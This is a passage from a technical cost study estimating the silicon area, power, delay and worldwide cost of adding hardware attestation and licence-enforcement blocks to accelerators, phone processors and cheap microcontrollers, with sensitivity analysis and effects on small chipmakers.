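| Standby power per mm² (guesses) | 170 mW | 160 µW | 6.5 µW | 3.3 µW |
| Chips sold a year with the same block (guesses) | 3, 1 or 0.1 million | 200, 30 or 3 million | 500, 50 or 3 million | 2,000, 300 or 30 million |

The last row lists the volumes for the low, central and high cost estimates. The silicon costs assume wafer prices of $18,000, $20,000, $1,800 and $500. The standby power figures for the two middle chips come from OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024), which estimates that a chip of 4.3 million gates leaks about 0.03 milliwatts. The results do not name the manufacturing process, so applying that figure to other chips is a guess.

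### How much circuitry each level needs

| Chip and level | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or phone, attestation | small secure processor, 0.02 mm² | Caliptra 1, 0.38 mm² | upper limit for Caliptra, 1 mm² |
| Accelerator, licensing | Caliptra 1 and 1,000 licence blocks, 0.8 mm² | Caliptra 2 and 10,000 blocks, 4.8 mm² | upper limit and 10,000 larger blocks, 14 mm² |
| Phone, licensing | hardened small processor and 10 blocks, 0.07 mm² | Caliptra 2 and 100 blocks, 0.62 mm² | upper limit and 1,000 blocks, 2.3 mm² |
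| One-dollar, attestation | key store and locks, with cryptography in software, 0.01 mm² | compact signature and hash engines, 0.03 mm² | Pluton as in the MT3620, 0.66 mm² |
| One-dollar, licensing | 100,000-gate hardened block, 0.11 mm² | some OpenTitan parts, 0.78 mm² | more OpenTitan parts, 1.9 mm² |
| Five-cent, attestation | one-bit AES engine, 0.05 mm² | eight-bit AES engine, 0.06 mm² | elliptic-curve engine, 0.28 mm² |
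| Five-cent, licensing | masked AES, no stored count, 0.15 mm² | masked AES, stored count and sensors, 0.27 mm² | 100,000-gate hardened block, 1.45 mm² |

The upper limit for Caliptra comes from SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, which quotes an engineer on the project as saying the core is well under 1 mm² on a 7 nm-class process. The licence blocks are Petrie's, with their basic area tripled in the phone and in the accelerator's high case to allow for a hash engine and wiring. The numbers of blocks in a phone and the 100,000-gate block size are guesses. The block size is based on the 20,500 gates of a compact public-key design, multiplied by four for hardening, plus a counter and alarms.

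The central estimate for licensing on the one-dollar chip uses OpenTitan's gate counts. It includes the duplicated processor (262,500 gates), start-up ROM (63,000), random source (110,800), alarm handler (78,200), life-cycle controller (27,400) and HMAC hash engine (32,700). An eighth of the main memory adds 92,500 gates, for a total of about 667,000. At 40 nm these take up 0.71 mm², and antifuses for five years of hourly counts bring the total to 0.78 mm². This estimate assumes that software replaces the public-key engine, as Ciani and colleagues suggest for small designs. The high estimate adds the public-key engine, the fuse controller, more memory and more random-number hardware. Neither estimate includes KMAC, the largest cryptographic engine at 472,500 gates, because HMAC can do the necessary hashing.

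### Costs outside the silicon

Writing keys, running a secure site and paying engineers follow one formula:

other cost per chip = 0.4 cents + ($550,000 + development cost ÷ 3) ÷ chips sold per year

The 0.4 cents pays for tester time and a certificate, and the $550,000 is roughly the yearly cost of a secure site and certificate authority. The formula spreads development costs, all of which are guesses, over three years of sales. It assumes $2 million for attestation, enough for five person-years and a $500,000 security evaluation, and $7 million for licensing, enough for twenty person-years and $1 million of evaluation. The five-cent chip has simpler circuits and needs no certificate, so its figures are $600,000 for attestation, $3 million for licensing and 0.3 cents per chip.

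Chipmakers still pay for engineering when they use a free design. CHIPS Alliance lists dozens of requirements for chipmakers that use Caliptra, one such design, and many of these requirements call for a written statement of conformance.

### The estimates

Each cell gives the low, central and high values. The design with the lowest cost doesn't always have the lowest delay, because the smallest circuits are often the slowest.

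**Attestation level**

| | Accelerator | Phone or laptop | One-dollar | Five-cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added area, mm² | 0.02 / 0.38 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.38 / 1 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.06 / 0.28 |
| Share of die | 0.002 / 0.05 / 0.1% | 0.02 / 0.4 / 1% | 0.2 / 0.6 / 13% | 5 / 6 / 28% |
| Silicon, cents | 0.8 / 16 / 42 | 0.7 / 13 / 35 | 0.03 / 0.1 / 2 | 0.09 / 0.11 / 0.53 |
| Other unit costs, cents | 41 / 122 / 1,220 | 1 / 4.5 / 41 | 0.6 / 2.8 / 41 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 2.8 |
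| Standby power | 3 / 65 / 170 mW | 3 / 60 / 160 µW | 0.07 / 0.2 / 4 µW | 0.15 / 0.2 / 0.9 µW |
| Start-up delay, ms | 7 / 70 / 350 | 7 / 70 / 350 | 2 / 5 / 600 | 0 / 0 / 290 |
| Delay per attestation, ms | 0.2 / 2 / 21 | 2 / 50 / 2,100 | 11 / 21 / 115 | 2 / 2 / 290 |
| Central total | $1.38 | 18 cents | 2.9 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Share of chip price | 0.007% | 0.3% | 3% | 13% |

**Licensing level**

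| | Accelerator | Phone or laptop | One-dollar | Five-cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added area, mm² | 0.8 / 4.8 / 14 | 0.07 / 0.62 / 2.3 | 0.11 / 0.78 / 1.9 | 0.15 / 0.27 / 1.45 |
| Share of die | 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.7% | 0.07 / 0.6 / 2.3% | 2 / 16 / 38% | 15 / 27 / 145% |
| Silicon, cents | 34 / 201 / 580 | 2.5 / 22 / 80 | 0.3 / 2.3 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 2.8 |
| Other unit costs, cents | 97 / 289 / 2,880 | 1.8 / 10 / 147 | 1 / 6.2 / 97 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 5.5 |
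| Standby power | 0.14 / 0.8 / 2.4 W | 11 / 100 / 370 µW | 0.7 / 5 / 12 µW | 0.5 / 0.9 / 5 µW |
| Start-up delay, ms | 7 / 70 / 350 | 7 / 70 / 350 | 10 / 70 / 700 | 1 / 10 / 130 |
| Delay per attestation, ms | 0.2 / 2 / 21 | 2 / 50 / 2,100 | 20 / 140 / 540 | 5 / 10 / 130 |
| Central total | $4.90 | 32 cents | 8.5 cents | 1.3 cents |
| Share of chip price | 0.02% | 0.5% | 9% | 27% |

The phone's high estimate for licensing includes 50 cents for a separate storage chip like Apple's.

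The start-up delays for accelerators and phones assume a hash engine as fast as OpenTitan's and guessed firmware sizes of 1, 10 or 50 megabytes. They exclude any wait for a licence issuer to reply. For the one-dollar chip, the longest delays come from hashing 2 megabytes in software. Its licensing figures assume that masking makes a software signature 5 to 20 times slower. The attestation delays for phones and laptops are timings of whole TPMs, so their central value is much higher than the accelerator's even though the circuits are the same size.

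In the central estimates, other costs exceed silicon costs for every chip except the phone processor, which has expensive silicon and high sales. Standby power matters most for the one-dollar chip. A typical coin-cell sensor uses 6 microwatts, so a licensing block that constantly drew 5 more would cut its battery life from 12.8 years to about 7. Designers would have to switch most of the block off between uses.

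### Why the percentage rises as chips shrink

A single licence block of 40,000 transistors, or 10,000 gates, shows why small chips bear a larger burden:

| | Accelerator | Phone or laptop | One-dollar | Five-cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one block | 0.0004 mm² | about 0.0004 mm² | 0.011 mm² | 0.133 mm² |
| Share of die | 0.00005% | 0.0004% | 0.2% | 13% |

The share is about 250,000 times as large in the five-cent chip as in the accelerator. The accelerator's die is 814 times as large as the five-cent chip's, and each gate at 180 nm takes up about 310 times as much area as one at 5 nm. Multiplying these two ratios gives the factor of about 250,000.

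Moving the cheapest chips to a newer process would reduce the second factor but not the first. At 40 nm the block would shrink to 0.011 mm². The rest of the chip would shrink too, except for the pads that connect it to its pins, which would barely change.

### Functions the chips already have

The estimates above assume each chip starts with no security hardware, but many chips already have most of it. Accelerators such as the H100 seem to have the features Petrie's firmware licensing scheme needs. Phone processors and recent PC processors usually have protected keys and can attest. Some one-dollar microcontrollers can do the same with new software.

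| | Accelerator | Phone or laptop | One-dollar | Five-cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that already have a root of trust (guesses) | 90% | 90% | 30% | none |
| New silicon for attestation | none | none | none | 0.06 mm² |
| New cost for attestation | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.7 cents |
| New silicon for licensing | 4.3 mm² | 0.13 mm² | 0.39 mm² (guess) | 0.27 mm² |
| New cost for licensing | $4.70 | 15 cents | 7.3 cents | 1.3 cents |

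The new costs for the first three chips apply only if the chip already has a root of trust. The 0.4 cents for attestation covers a certificate and adding the chip to a registry. Existing hardware reduces the cost of licensing much less, because few chips have a counter that can stop the chip from working, and the development cost remains.

The 30 per cent for one-dollar chips is the weakest of these guesses, and it should rise. IoT Analytics says hardware roots of trust are becoming mandatory in internet-connected devices. Yole Group's *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle* identifies smart-card and secure microcontrollers as the fastest-growing part of the market and forecasts that their sales will rise 13.5 per cent a year to about $7 billion in 2030.

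### Shipments and world totals

The research firm Omdia estimated microcontroller sales at about $22.1 billion in 2025, according to heise's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* forecast an average price of $1.01 for that year. Dividing sales by price gives about 22 billion chips, although the two firms may not count the same products.

Other sources support the sales figure better than the chip count. Cailian Press' *AI Drives Semiconductor Industry Recovery* cites a Frost & Sullivan forecast of $21 billion for 2025, and IoT Analytics counted $23.2 billion in 2024. But CompoTech Asia's *全球 MCU 市場格局* (2026), a trade-magazine article, reports 44.2 billion chips at an average of 72 cents. It also attributes sales of $31.85 billion to Omdia, which contradicts heise. Its chip count may still be partly right, since Design & Reuse's *Microcontrollers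 Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound* (2022) reports shipments of 30.9 billion in 2021 and forecasts 35.8 billion for 2026. The world total therefore uses 22 billion chips, and the sensitivity test uses 44 billion as the high figure.

None of these sources counts the cheapest chips separately. CompoTech Asia reports shipments of 17.7 billion 8-bit and 16-bit microcontrollers at an average price of 47 cents, so most were not five-cent chips. The estimate assumes 5 billion five-cent chips, which leaves 17 billion others at an average of $1.29. It uses these to represent the one-dollar class, though they include car chips that cost several dollars.

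The shipment figures for the larger processors are also guesses, at 1.7 billion for phones, tablets and PCs and 10 million for accelerators. At the assumed prices, the four classes together would have sold for about $324 billion. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) reports worldwide chip sales of $795.6 billion, so the four classes would make up 41 per cent of the total. That share is plausible, but it doesn't confirm the individual guesses.

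| Class | Shipments in 2025 | Average price | Attestation, full cost | Attestation, new cost | Licensing, full cost | Licensing, new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10 million | $20,000 | $14 million | $1 million | $49 million | $47 million |
| Phones and laptops | 1.7 billion | $60 | $300 million | $36 million | $540 million | $280 million |
| One-dollar | 17 billion | $1.29 | $500 million | $370 million | $1,450 million | $1,390 million |
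| Five-cent | 5 billion | 5 cents | $33 million | $33 million | $67 million | $67 million |
| Total | 23.7 billion | | $0.85 billion | $0.44 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

The full cost assumes every chip starts with no security hardware, and the new cost subtracts the cost of the hardware many already have. Even the larger licensing total is about 0.25 per cent of worldwide chip sales. Nearly 80 per cent of the new licensing cost falls on one-dollar microcontrollers, because there are so many of them. Less than 3 per cent falls on accelerators.

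The totals for 2026 should be higher, because Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) predicts that the microcontroller market will grow by well over 10 per cent.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the $1.8 billion of new licensing costs.

| Input | Range tested | World total |
|---|---|---|
| One-dollar chips sold a year with the same block | 500 million to 10 million | $0.9–5.7 billion |
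| Microcontrollers shipped | 22 billion to 44 billion | $1.8–3.6 billion |
| Development cost, except for five-cent chips | $3 million to $14 million | $1.2–2.7 billion |
| Size of the one-dollar chip's block | 0.11 to 1.9 mm² | $1.5–2.3 billion |
| Phone and laptop processors with a root of trust | 100% to none | $1.7–2.0 billion |
| Price of a 40 nm wafer | $1,125 to $3,000 | $1.7–2.0 billion |
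| Five-cent chips shipped | 2 billion to 17.7 billion | $1.7–1.9 billion |

The total depends far more on how many chips share a design than on the size of the circuits. Making the one-dollar chip's block 17 times as large raises the total by about half, while cutting the number of chips per design from 500 million to 10 million multiplies it by six. Knowing how often manufacturers could reuse a block would therefore improve the world estimate more than better measurements of silicon area would.

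### Would a mandate make the hardware cheap?

The central estimate could be too high, because a legal requirement would encourage manufacturers to share designs. If each block goes into 50 million chips a year, the 17 billion one-dollar chips would require 340 separate blocks. Yole Group lists about sixty microcontroller suppliers, so each would develop five or six blocks on average. Suppliers could need that many for different processes and product families. But if each developed only one, other costs would fall from 6.2 to 1.4 cents per chip, and the new cost of licensing worldwide would fall to about $1 billion.

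Higher volume helps the five-cent chip less. Even with unlimited sales, the silicon and key-writing for licensing would cost 0.8 cents, or 16 per cent of the chip's price. Attestation would cost about 0.4 cents, or 8 per cent. Testing many chips at once could reduce the key-writing cost, but the silicon would get cheaper only if wafers got cheaper or the manufacturer moved to a newer process.

### Thin margins and small firms

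Makers of cheap chips may have little profit from which to pay for the additions. CompoTech Asia reports that prices of low-end and mid-range general-purpose microcontrollers fell 8 to 15 per cent in 2025, as Chinese manufacturers undercut larger international competitors by 40 to 60 per cent. One of those Chinese manufacturers, Cmsemicon (中微半导), made a profit, excluding one-off items, of 15 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 21 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to its July earnings forecast, *2026年半年度业绩预告的自愿性披露公告* (2026).

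On a five-cent chip, those margins would be 0.75 to 1.05 cents. Attestation would cost 0.7 cents, which is most of the profit, and licensing would cost 1.3 cents, which exceeds it. Manufacturers would therefore have to raise prices. A rule that applied to all of them would make this easier, at least in the countries that enforced it.

Wafer supply is another constraint. 中微半导 attributes part of its growth to AI, which has raised demand for microcontrollers and taken up some of the factory capacity that would have made them. Making a five-cent chip 27 per cent larger would reduce the number that fit on a wafer by about a fifth. While factories are full, the manufacturer would pay for the extra silicon and also lose the profit on the chips it could no longer make.

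Fixed costs take up a larger share of sales at small firms. Yole Group says the top six suppliers produce more than 80 per cent of the world's microcontrollers. Applying that share to Omdia's $22.1 billion gives the six average sales of about $2.9 billion each, and leaves an average of about $82 million for each of the other 54 or so. Development and the secure site for a licensing block would cost roughly $2.9 million a year, which is 0.1 per cent of sales for the average large supplier and 3.5 per cent for the average small one. Large suppliers would probably need several blocks, but even ten would cost them only 1 per cent of sales.

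Licensing would be hardest for the smallest firms. A company that sold 3 million one-dollar chips a year would pay 97 cents per chip in other costs for it, nearly the price of the chip. The company could buy a secure element with keys already installed for about 80 cents, but a secure element can't measure the main processor's work. Sharing a finished block with other firms would save much more.

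Some of the checking is already fast. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018), an earlier version of the VRASED paper, reports that a desktop computer checked all the required properties of the added hardware in 0.3 seconds. Engineers still had to write those properties and the design, but a small firm that reused both could repeat the check at almost no cost.
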